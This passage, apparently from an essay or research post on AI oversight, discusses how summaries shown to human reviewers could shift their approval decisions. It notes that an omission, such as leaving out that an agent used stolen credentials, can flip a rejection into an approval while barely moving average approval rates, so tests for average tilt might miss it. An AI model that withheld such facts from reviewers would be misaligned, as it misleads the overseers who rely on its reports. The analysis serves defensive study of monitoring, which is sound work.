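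However, organisations often use human reviewers because some decisions are close. The calculation also assumes that every summary shifts its case by the same small amount, which is more plausible for wording than for omissions. Leaving out that an agent used stolen credentials can turn a clear rejection into an approval. Such omissions could do serious harm while barely changing the approval rate, so a test for an average tilt might miss them.
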